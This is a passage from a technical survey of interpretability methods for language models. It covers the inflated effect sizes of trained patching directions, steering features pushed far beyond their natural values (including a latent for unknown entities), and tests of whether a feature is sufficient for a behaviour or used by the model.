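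$$\frac{1}{2}\left(a^\top\delta + \lVert a\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\right)$$

This is the formula for $\lambda_1$ with $a$ in place of $g$. It stays positive when $a^\top\delta$ is zero, so a patch can make a head attend to a position that would otherwise get little attention. The head then copies information from that position to a place where it can affect the answer.

To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run. At the verb in the movie review, the DAS effect fell from $0.86T$ to $0.09T$. Across all sites, fixing attention removed 58% of the summed excess over $G$, and at the off-route sites it removed 75% of the summed DAS effect. 90% of the summed whole-state effect remained, so the procedure did not simply break the model. Attention accounted for more than half of the DAS effect on tasks about negation and questions, but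 only about a fifth on agreement.

### CausalGym and the sentiment direction again

CausalGym's controls had already given reason to doubt DAS's high scores. Arora and colleagues replaced the correct answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", trained directions for these, and subtracted the new scores from the originals. In Pythia-1b, this reduced the DAS score from 10.74 to 3.34, below a linear classifier's 4.24. They concluded that access to the model's outputs during training accounts for much of DAS's advantage. DAS also found effects in a model with newly initialised weights.

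A control like this gives one correction for a whole task, whereas whole-state patching shows whether the trained network produces the effect at a particular site. Arora and colleagues published results for 261 combinations of task and model size, and DAS scored above whole-state patching in 251 of them. The other methods rarely did.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found an error in the released code that swapped the token positions of the two prompts, affecting 19 of the 29 tasks. They corrected it and reran those tasks in the five smallest models. The difference of means rose to 96 to 98% of the whole-state score, closing most of the gap, but DAS still scored about 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score.

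One of CausalGym's maps shows how an excess can mislead. In the task, the model should continue a sentence with "any" if it starts with "No" and with "some" if it starts with "The". From their DAS map of Pythia-1b, Arora and colleagues inferred that the negation moves from the first word to "that", then to the auxiliary verb and then to the main verb. Whole-state patching confirmed this path. But from layer 6 to layer 8, DAS still had its largest effect, $1.1T$ to $1.4T$, at the first word, where the whole activation had an effect of at most $0.06T$ because the network had already moved the information to later words.

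The sentiment direction is a weaker example. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment in Pythia-1.4b, it scored 114.7%, with a 95% band from 85.0 to 137.4%. The score was not reliably above 100% in any of the seven models they tested, although Pythia-410m came close, scoring 198.8% on very few test prompts. The original code also trained the direction by patching only the adjective, whereas the published score comes from patching every position. The 109.8% score is therefore weak evidence about what the objective does, and the case for a systematic excess rests on CausalGym and the new experiments.

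Benchmarks that count correct answers can fail to show that part of an activation has a larger effect than the whole. At the readout, DAS had significantly higher accuracy than the whole activation in only 555 of the 1,103 cases where its effect exceeded $T$. If patching the whole activation already changes every answer, a larger shift in the logits cannot raise the accuracy further.

### A check for reporting trained effects

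Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect $e$ of a trained direction:

1. Measure $G^*$, the whole-state effect at the same site in its best context, with a confidence interval. At the readout, or when patching every position of a layer, it equals $T$.
2. Report the ratio $e/G^*$. If its interval lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
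3. If $G^*$ is not clearly above zero but $e$ is, do not take $e$ as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the patch with attention fixed. Once the best context is known, the check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. It works for a direction found by any method. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects in multiples of $T$. The last row comes from a different prompt, about a doctor who mentions vaccination.

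| Site | $e$ | $G^*$ | $e/G^*$ | Share of $e$ removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 88% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 12% |

At "sweet", the DAS direction has a smaller effect than the whole activation, which is not evidence against the direction. At "cherished", the site contributes to the answer, but nearly nine tenths of the direction's reported effect is in excess of the whole activation's effect. The last two sites do not contribute to the answer.

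The check measures the size of a direction's effect, so it cannot show whether the direction is the right one. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 Small had a larger effect than its whole activation, yet several other tests supported it. A misleading direction can also pass the check by having exactly the same effect as the whole activation. A high ratio is therefore a reason to discount the size of the effect, but further tests are needed to judge whether the direction is right.

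### Limits of the theory and the reference

The additive decomposition and the range hold only to first order. The approximation is good at the readout, where the predicted whole-state effect differed from $T$ by a median of at most 3.8% in every model. The main exception was Gemma-2-9B, which passes its final logits through a function that limits their size. Its largest effect exceeded the predicted maximum on 47 of 71 tasks, but on none after Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the limit. Inside the network, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention, so the theory is only a rough guide there. The reporting check does not depend on the theory, because the check compares effects measured by running the model.

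The whole-state reference can miss a contribution. $G^*$ includes at most one other position, so it misses effects that require three positions together. It also misses information at the earlier tokens of a phrase, because the patches replace only the last token. Backup components can hide the importance of a site. If two features that the model uses cancel at a site, the whole-state effect will be near zero even though each feature has an effect.

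The decomposition applies to orthogonal parts. SAE latents are generally not orthogonal, so their separate effects may not add up to the effect of the whole, though one can still compare each latent's effect with that of patching the whole state. All fourteen models were base models. Every experiment copied values between prompts, so the figures do not carry over to steering, where the experimenter chooses how far to move the activation.

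## Features that steer behaviour only beyond their natural range

A feature can track a concept and change a behaviour when pushed far enough, yet have no effect on that behaviour at the values it takes on unedited inputs. Each of these three properties needs its own test.

### Tracking without control, and control without tracking

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured tracking and control separately for 100 random SAE latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens whose logits its direction would raise most if the model converted it straight into logits. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the latent by ten times the strength of the most active latent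 there. They then took the best-ranked token in the list, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, and computed

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is the value of $P$ with the push minus its value without it.

Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero, while the last third showed the reverse. One latent in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, but strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. This latent may still track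 something. If it activated on the words just before "hair", its input score would still be zero, because those words are not in its list.

Selecting latents by output score makes steering work better. On the AxBench benchmark, latents with an output score of at least 0.1 reached 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 0.470 in layer 31. Arad and colleagues' own runs without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter improved scores by a factor of about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. They report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered results with the benchmark's published SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. The output score is measured with a very large push, so it doesn't show how a latent affects behaviour at its natural values.

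Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, found a similar split when they compared ways of constructing a direction on 15 tasks in ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Differences of mean activations were best at detecting a concept, while directions built from gradients were best at changing the output. Averaging gradients with respect to the activations, instead of averaging the activations, roughly doubled the steering effect in the same activation space, provided that they also selected the layer.

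This is unsurprising, since a gradient measures the output's sensitivity even along dormant directions. Drechsel and Herbold chose the steering strength that had the largest effect without lowering a language-modelling score by more than 1%. That limit excludes steering that badly damages the model's text, but it does not keep the feature within its natural range. Position also explains part of the difference. Activations can differ between "he" and "she" only once the word is in the text, whereas steering has to act before the model writes it. When Drechsel and Herbold selected SAE latents at the earlier position, the average intervention score rose from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the scores of the gradient methods.

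A feature can track a concept almost perfectly without giving any control over the model's behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B about invented entities, with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" One SAE latent in layer 22 was active on 88% of the fake entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused to answer. The difference-of-means direction separated fake from real entities perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less.

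Sometimes a small push is enough to control behaviour. In the same model, Galeone and colleagues found a single direction that both predicted and controlled whether an answer would wrap JSON in code fences. A push of 0.6% of the activation's length, applied in six late layers, removed the fences from every answer. Most of their tests used only 20 to 55 questions per condition, but these effects were nearly all or nothing.

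### The unknown-entity latent

The best-studied example of a feature that both tracks a property and controls behaviour comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether a model represents that it lacks facts about a person or a film. The researchers prompted the base version of Gemma 2 2B to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong.

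For each SAE latent, they computed the share of unknown entities on which it was active at the last token of the name, then subtracted the same share for known entities. They excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens and ranked the rest by their lowest score across the four entity types. The top-ranked latent, in layer 15, activates on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". They repeated the search with the signs reversed and found a known-entity latent in layer 13, which activates on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

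Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model. They added the unknown-entity latent's direction at the last token of the name and at the template tokens that end the prompt, with a strength of about twice the typical length of the residual stream. The model declined to answer almost every question. When they instead steered with the known-entity latent and asked about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, the model invented a date of birth.

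As evidence of how this works, they found that steering with the unknown-entity latent made certain attention heads, which extract facts from the tokens of a name, attend to the name less. They also edited the weights so that no component could write along the latent's direction, and refusals fell sharply. This edit is the most direct test of whether the model uses the latent, because it removes something from the model instead of steering it.

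Che and Li audited both latents in the chat model. On 800 held-out entities, the unknown-entity latent separated unknown from known with an AUROC of 0.745. The AUROC is the probability that the latent has a higher value on a randomly chosen unknown entity than on a randomly chosen known one, so the latent ranks about a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. The known-entity latent scored 0.874 on the corresponding task.

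The steering result also replicated. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering at the lower end of the published strengths raised abstention from 33.0% to 79.0%, an increase of 46.0 points (95% interval 40.5 to 51.5). A response counts as an abstention if, instead of giving a real answer, it expresses uncertainty, claims inability, declines or rejects the question's premise.

The rate is lower than the original near-100% partly because the two studies scored responses differently. Ferrando and colleagues searched the responses for set phrases, a method that would give the new steered responses a rate of 92.3%. Che and Li used a language model as the judge and told it to count a response as an answer if it gave one, even hesitantly. The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.94 on responses that two people had also labelled.

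### Setting the latent to a natural value

To compare steering with the latent's ordinary variation, one has to know what value the steering produces. For a residual stream $r$, the SAE's encoder computes a score

$$p(r) = w^\top r + b$$

and the latent is active when this score exceeds a threshold. On 400 new questions about unknown entities, the unedited score had a median of 4.8 at the last token of the name. The 95th percentile was 15.8, and the highest value was 31.7.

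Steering adds a multiple of a different vector, the latent's decoder direction $d$. Since $w^\top d$ is about 0.28, adding $400d$ raises the score by about 113. The median steered score is 117.8, almost four times the highest score on any unedited question.

Che and Li ran each of the new questions three times: unedited, with the latent at 15.5, and with the latent at 117.8. The lower target was the 95th percentile on a separate set of 88 questions. To reach a target $z^*$, they replaced $r$ with

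$$r' = r + \frac{z^* - p(r)}{w^\top d}\,d$$

Substituting $r'$ into the score formula gives exactly $z^*$, but the researchers used an estimate of $w^\top d$, so they checked the result by rerunning the encoder on the edited activations. The median scores were 15.45 and 116.9, close to the targets.

| Latent's value at the last token of the name | Abstentions in 400 questions | Rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
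| unedited | 148 | 37.0% | – |
| 15.5 | 154 | 38.5% | +1.5 points (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| 117.8 | 196 | 49.0% | +12.0 points |

The change in abstention at the natural value was small, and its interval includes zero. The high value raised abstention by 10.5 points more than the natural one, with an interval from 6.4 to 14.6. As a positive control, Che and Li also applied a natural-range edit to a refusal direction. They set its projection to the average for prompts that tell the model to refuse, which raised refusals by 29.0 points on 100 prompts.

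The edit to 15.5 was more than twice as large as the difference that the latent is supposed to signal. It raises the score of a typical question by about 10.7, while in matched questions the score is on average only 4.6 higher for unknown entities than for known ones. Swapping the latent's values between such matched questions also has little effect, as the next section discusses.

The study does not show where the effect begins. If abstention rose in proportion to the score, a rise of 12.0 points for an increase of about 112 would imply a rise of 1.1 points for an increase of 10.7. The observed change was 1.5 points, so the results fit a straight line as well as they fit a threshold just above the natural range. In both cases the latent's natural values make almost no difference at this token, as dormancy requires. But only a threshold would suggest that the pathway is switched off on ordinary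 inputs. If the effect is linear, the pathway is always active and the latent's natural variation is too small to matter. Testing more doses, including some between 15.5 and 31.7, could distinguish the two.

### How many tokens the edit covers

In the dose study, which edits only the last token of the name, abstention rises by 1.5 points at the latent's natural value and by 12.0 points at the high dose. These two figures give the fair comparison for strength. The published steering raises abstention by 46.0 points, but it edits every token from the end of the name to the end of the prompt, so comparing it with the 1.5 points would mix the effect of strength with the effect of editing more tokens. At the last token of the name, the published steering and the high dose both bring the latent to about 117.8. The two experiments used different samples of questions, but their unedited rates differed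 by only 4 points, so most of the published effect must come from the additional tokens.

This also limits how strongly the audit counts against the original claim. Che and Li did not set the latent to natural values at all the later tokens together, so such an edit might have a larger effect. A test at one token also cannot refute the result of the weight edit by Ferrando and colleagues, which covered every token and layer. But that edit removed everything that any component writes along the direction, not only what this latent represents in layer 15. The model may well use something along the direction, while the latent's value at the end of the name has little influence on whether the model answers.

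### A test with two names for the same thing

Che and Li tested the known-entity latent with a change that occurs in ordinary questions, swapping an entity's common name for a rare one. For example, a question about the genre of the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* can instead call it "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name, and the latent's value was also higher. If the latent produces this gain in accuracy, copying its value from the common-name question into the rare-name question should raise accuracy there too.

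| Change to the rare-name question | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| use the common name instead | +11.2 points (7.6 to 14.8) |
| copy the whole activation at the last token of the name | +10.6 points (7.2 to 14.0) |
| copy only the known-entity latent's value | −0.2 points (−2.0 to 1.6) |

Copying the whole activation (middle row) recovers nearly all of the advantage, so the experimenters were editing a place that carries it. The last row therefore shows that the latent's value contributes none of the advantage by itself. The edits also set the latent accurately, with a median error of 0.5% of its standard deviation.

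But a whole activation carries much more than familiarity, including which game the question is about, and the model may not reliably identify the game from a rare alias. A signal of familiarity alone could not supply that missing identity, even if the model also needed the signal. The test therefore shows that the latent's value is not enough on its own, but the model may still rely on it when the identity is already clear. Lowering the latent in the common-name questions and measuring accuracy would test this reliance more directly.

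### How to run a dose study

The procedure that Che and Li used works for any feature whose value one can read and write:

1. Measure the feature on unedited inputs, using the same model, type of prompt and token position as the planned edit. Report a high percentile and the number of inputs as well as the maximum, because the maximum tends to rise as one adds inputs.
2. Choose at least one value inside this range and one at the level that steering reaches. Several values in between help to show whether the effect grows steadily or starts suddenly.
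3. Write each value into the activation, then run the encoder again to see what value the edit achieved. Adding $15.5d$ to the unknown-entity latent would raise its score by only 4.4.
4. Keep the layer, the tokens, the method of writing and the questions the same for every dose, and compare each edited answer with the unedited answer to the same question.
5. Include a control that is known to work at natural values. Without one, a null result could mean that the test is too weak to detect anything.

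*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives an example of why steering should be tested at more than one coefficient. Without steering, the model continues "My favorite sport is" with baseball. Steering with a latent for mentions of tennis changes the answer to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and produces text about tennis only at a coefficient of 2. A researcher who tested only the smaller coefficient would conclude that the latent was mislabelled, while testing only the larger one would miss the unexpected switch to soccer.

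### Steering vectors far longer than natural changes

The unknown-entity latent is one feature in a small model, but other methods of steering have produced a similar result. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied function vectors, which represent a task such as translation. They made each vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate the task with ten examples. They then added the vector to prompts in which they had shuffled the examples' answers, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task.

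The researchers paired each prompt with a correct version and used the difference between the two prompts' last-token activations to measure the size of the natural change. They scored each intervention by dividing its effect by the effect of copying the correct prompt's last-token activations into the chosen layer and all later layers.

| | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
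|---|---|---|
| Median length of the natural change | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Length of the steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Effect of the vector at full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Effect of the vector at natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Effect of copying the whole activation in one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |

The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change, and at natural length they did almost nothing. The choice of site may explain that failure. The last row shows that even the correct prompt's own activation had no effect when Shih and colleagues copied it into this one layer and token. The site therefore does not carry the task by itself, and a natural-sized edit there had little chance of succeeding in any direction. The result still shows that steering can succeed without recreating the state the model reaches when it performs the task. It covers only one task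 and one layer per model, which they selected because steering worked well there.

In the same paper, an edit of natural size does change the model's behaviour. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. At the token for the current state, they shifted the activation by the average difference between two states, within a 16-dimensional subspace, without changing the written text. The model computed the next state from the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits in random subspaces. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match.

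That is better evidence than a changed answer alone, because a push towards a fixed answer would not adapt to the next move. But the researchers had trained the model to write down this state, which may have made it unusually easy to find and edit.

### Why a feature might need a large push

Well before these studies, *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported that interesting steering effects in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model than the others in this section, typically required values outside a latent's observed range, often up to ten times its maximum. The suggested reason is that several latents are normally active together, and steering changes only one.

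If that is right, a feature can fail a dose study even though the model uses it. Suppose five latents each contribute a fifth of a signal, and the output changes only when most of the signal is present. Setting one latent to a natural value would then leave the output unchanged, although the model uses all five. Setting it to several times its usual value could make up for the other four. Setting the whole group to natural values at once would test this explanation.

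A large push can also act through features that the experimenter did not mean to change. SAE directions are not at right angles to each other, so adding $\alpha d$ moves the activation along another latent's direction $d_k$ by

$$\alpha\,d^\top d_k$$

Suppose the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1. The published steering with $\alpha = 400$ then moves the activation 40 units along $d_k$. Bringing a typical question to the natural value of 15.5 takes $\alpha \approx 38$, which moves the activation less than 4 units along $d_k$.

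*Look Before You Steer* (2026) provides some evidence that the steering strength needed to change behaviour depends partly on which other directions lie near the feature. Steering with latents that had many close neighbours made a model refuse at lower strengths than steering with isolated latents did, and one could predict this difference from the SAE's weights before steering. Keeping a feature's value within its natural range reduces the influence of nearby directions, but the edited activation as a whole may still be one that no input could produce.

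## Whether a feature is sufficient for a behaviour and whether the model uses it

Setting a latent to a natural value shows whether that value changes the behaviour, but not how much of the behaviour the latent accounts for. To measure that, Che and Li take pairs of inputs that differ in the behaviour, copy the feature's value from one to the other, and compare the effect with the difference in behaviour between the two inputs. They ask to what extent the feature's natural values reproduce the behaviour in an input that lacks it (sufficiency), and to what extent the model's own computation depends on those values (use).

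### Installation, removal and downstream rescue

Each pair has a target input $c_1$, on which the behaviour is stronger, and a comparison input $c_0$. In the entity task, $c_1$ asks about an unknown entity, $c_0$ asks the same type of question about a known one, and the behaviour is abstention. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_0$ be the feature's natural values on the two inputs, and let $y_{ij}$ be the average behaviour on input $c_i$ when the feature has the value $Z_j$. On unedited inputs the two indices are equal, so the natural contrast is

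$$\Delta_{nat} = y_{11} - y_{00}$$

Installation copies $Z_1$ into the comparison input, and removal copies $Z_0$ into the target input. As fractions of the natural contrast, their effects are

$$\rho_{install} = \frac{y_{01} - y_{00}}{y_{11} - y_{00}}, \qquad \rho_{remove} = \frac{y_{11} - y_{10}}{y_{11} - y_{00}}$$

Downstream rescue starts with an edit at an early layer of the target run that changes both the feature and the behaviour. The experimenter then restores the feature to $Z_1$ at a later layer and leaves the early edit in place. With $y_U$ for the average behaviour under the early edit alone and $y_{U+R}$ for the average after the restoration, the fraction recovered is

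$$\rho_{rescue} = \frac{y_{U+R} - y_U}{y_{11} - y_U}$$

Che and Li call $\rho_{install}$ the sufficiency strength, and the larger of $\rho_{remove}$ and $\rho_{rescue}$ the use strength.

One of their cases is a difference-of-means direction between known and unknown entities in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the direction on a separate set of entities, then edited it in layer 15 at the last token of the name, on 400 pairs of questions.

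| Run | Abstentions in 400 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| known entity, unedited | 120 | 30.00% |
| known entity, unknown value installed | 280 | 70.00% |
| unknown entity, unedited | 299 | 74.75% |
| unknown entity, known value copied in | 287 | 71.75% |
| unknown entity, early edit in layer 12 | 249 | 62.25% |
| unknown entity, early edit, direction restored | 262 | 65.50% |

The natural contrast in abstention between known and unknown entities is 44.75 points. Installation raises abstention by 40 points, or 0.89 of the contrast, while removal lowers it by only 3 points, or 0.07 of the contrast. The early edit lowers abstention by 12.5 points, and restoring the direction recovers 3.25 of those points, or 0.26 of the drop. A researcher who ran only the installation would think that this direction explains nearly all of the contrast, while one who ran only the removal would think that it hardly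 matters.

### Results for five representations

Che and Li ran the same tests on a similar direction in Gemma 2 2B, on the two published entity latents in that model, and on a set of features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Representation | Pairs | Installed | Removed | Rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features, Pythia-70M | 232 | 0.946 (0.915 to 0.972) | 0.951 (0.910 to 0.981) | 0.877 (0.807 to 0.927) |
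| Llama direction | 400 | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Gemma direction | 148 | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 148 | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not run |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 148 | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not run |

The intervals for the published latents all include zero. The natural contrast in Gemma was only 41 abstentions in 148 questions, so a few changed answers can shift these fractions substantially. Installing the unknown-entity latent's value turned 13 answers into abstentions and 8 abstentions into answers, a net change of 5. The intervals are consistent with each latent accounting for up to a third of the contrast or slightly more, but not for most of it. The pairs can show a larger effect, since removing the dense direction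 at the same token on the same 148 pairs eliminated 0.61 of the contrast.

The agreement features are the positive case. In the circuits that Marks and colleagues found, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others promote the matching verb form. Che and Li took 147 of these features from six sites in the residual stream, all at the last token before the verb. The released test sentences reused the nouns on which the features had been annotated, so Che and Li wrote new sentences using 58 groups of nouns, with four constructions for each group. The natural contrast was 7.32 logits. Random feature sets of the same size and firing rate changed the logits by only 0.28 to 0.65.

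These high scores don't show that the model relies on the features at every site. The last of the six sites is the output of Pythia-70M's final layer, from which the model computes its logits. If the features there cover the difference between "is" and "are", the whole set will score close to 1 even if the features at the other five sites do nothing. The early edit also changed the logits by only 1.21 out of 7.32, so the rescue score describes a small part of the behaviour. And a set of 147 features is much more likely to cover a behaviour than a single latent is. The case is good evidence that the tests can detect a feature set that matters, but weaker evidence about where in the model it matters.

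### Two logic circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use two small circuits to explain why installing a feature and removing it can give different results. Suppose that features A and B are both on in the target input and both off in the comparison input. In an OR circuit, the behaviour appears if either feature is on. Removing A from the target input changes nothing because B is still on, while installing A in the comparison input produces the whole behaviour. In an AND circuit, the behaviour appears only if both features are on. Installing A changes nothing because B is still off, while removing A eliminates the behaviour.

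The table adds two more rules, and assumes that the early edit in the rescue test turns every feature off.

| The behaviour depends on | A installed | A removed | A rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the average of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| at least two of A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows show why Che and Li take the larger of removal and rescue as the use strength. When the feature is one of two interchangeable copies, only rescue detects it, and when it is one of two necessary parts, only removal does.

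The Gemma direction resembles the AND circuit because its removal score is higher than its installation score and its rescue score is low. The Llama direction resembles the OR circuit in its removal and installation scores but not in its rescue score. Restoring the Llama direction reversed only a quarter of the effect of the early edit. It should have reversed the whole effect if the direction were sufficient regardless of what the rest of the model was doing.

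A weak removal result therefore does not prove dormancy, which requires that copying the direction's natural values has almost no effect, whichever input receives them. The Llama direction fails this condition because installing it changes abstention by 40 points. Even when both tests give weak results, the behaviour may depend on the feature as part of a group. In the last row of the table, the behaviour depends entirely on A, B and C, but no test of A alone detects this. Finding such a group requires installing or removing several features together.

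### The interaction between a feature and the rest of the model

The gap between the two tests has an exact form. Subtracting the installation effect from the removal effect leaves

$$y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}$$

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls this the interaction. It measures how much the effect of the patched component depends on what the rest of the model is computing. Calculated from Che and Li's raw results, the interaction is −37 points for the Llama direction, +9.5 points for the Gemma direction, and only 0.03 logits for the agreement features.

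Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly over the relevant range, and that its upper bound shrinks as the two inputs' activations get closer. The two tests should therefore agree when the prompts are similar. The researchers ranked all attention heads in GPT-2 Small twice, once by each kind of patch. The rank correlation was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word. On the name task, it was 0.919 when the second prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it contained three different names. This may partly explain why the agreement features score alike in both tests. The agreement pairs differ only in whether the noun is singular or plural, while the entity pairs name two different entities.

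Installing a component and removing it can have effects of very different sizes, even for components that researchers know well. On the name task, the most important Name Mover head changes the logit difference by 2.575 when installed but by only 0.294 when removed. Removing the heads that detect the repeated name from an ordinary prompt has an effect, but installing them in a prompt without a repetition does almost nothing. A researcher who ranked heads by installation would therefore miss these heads. Some of the backup heads would be missed if the ranking were by removal.

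Part of the interaction can come from how behaviour is measured. Suppose two features each add 1 to an internal score, and the model abstains when the score reaches a threshold. The features form an OR circuit if the threshold is 1 and an AND circuit if it is 2, although each adds the same amount in both cases. Che and Li counted abstentions for the entity features but measured logits for agreement, so the two kinds of result are not fully comparable. A graded measure of the tendency to abstain might show a smaller gap in Llama.

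*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the two patching directions to sort the connections inside a circuit. A connection that only the removal-type search finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only the installation-type search finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find makes an additive contribution. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, the connections into an OR gate came almost exclusively from components with the same function, while those into an AND gate typically came from components with different functions, as expected if OR gates join interchangeable copies.

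But a pair of scores is not enough to identify the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined four backup heads with the pattern that suggests redundancy with the Name Movers. For three of them, removing the Name Movers changed the head's own effect by at most 0.02, so any redundancy these three have is with other components. Neither AND nor OR describes the heads outside the known circuit, which together help when the circuit is intact and harm when it is gone. Removing them all lowers the logit difference by 1.44 in the first case and raises it by 1.08 in the second.

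### Later components that compensate

Removing a feature that the model uses can also have little effect because later layers compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) replaced the output of one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed facts. For attention layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so dropout cannot be the general explanation for this compensation.

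*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same repair after removing single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete, but it varied a lot from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss. The paper attributed possibly 30% of it to the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so the normalisation scales up whatever remains. On the name task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the repair to two heads that normally make the right name less likely and do so less once the Name Movers are removed.

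The word "repair" suggests that something switches on in response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing has to. They studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the effect. Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied the signal $\lambda$ gradually, from its natural value at 1, through a neutral midpoint at 0, to the value for the opposite answer at −1. For a later component $r$, they measured its contribution to the answer and fitted a straight line:

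$$E_r(\lambda) = own_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Suppose that $own_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −2. In the undisturbed model the component contributes −1, so it counts against the answer. With the signal removed, it contributes +1. An experimenter who compared only these two points would think the component had begun to compensate for the missing signal, although the same linear function gives both values.

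Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also fit the doses that Ahmad and colleagues had held out, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the cases they checked. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven opposed the signal. Their main evidence comes from one task and one answer position, so it is too early to say that all self-repair works this way.

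Che and Li suggest that compensation could make Llama's removal score of 0.07 an underestimate. It could, but linear compensation would weaken installation as much as removal, so it cannot by itself explain the gap between the installation score of 0.89 and the removal score of 0.07. Explaining that gap requires a nonlinear response, such as a threshold or a second copy.

A backup copy of a component may be hard to find in the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect as a component that does nothing. The two can be distinguished only after removing the component that the backup replaces. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary components already removed, and ranks candidates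 by how much the effect increases.

Gong and colleagues tested their method on the name task, where removing the three Name Mover heads lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight known backup heads raise their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the backup heads were held at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so they account for part of the repair. The method's ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score based on the intact model. The AUROC was only 0.40 when other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed. The method was much less accurate in twelve tests on other prompts and mechanisms, where its average rank correlation with measured repair was 0.123.

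As a group, the known backups already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed anything. This fits a standing response better than a dormant reserve.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for backup circuits in four models. After removing the circuit for animacy, the researchers ran the same search on what remained and found no compact circuit that could perform the task, though a diffuse backup is still possible. A weak effect from removing a feature is therefore not enough to show that other components are compensating. Researchers can test for compensation by removing the feature together with its suspected copies, or by holding later components at their original outputs during the removal, and checking whether the effect grows. Che and Li report neither test for the Llama direction.

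### How a value is written into the model

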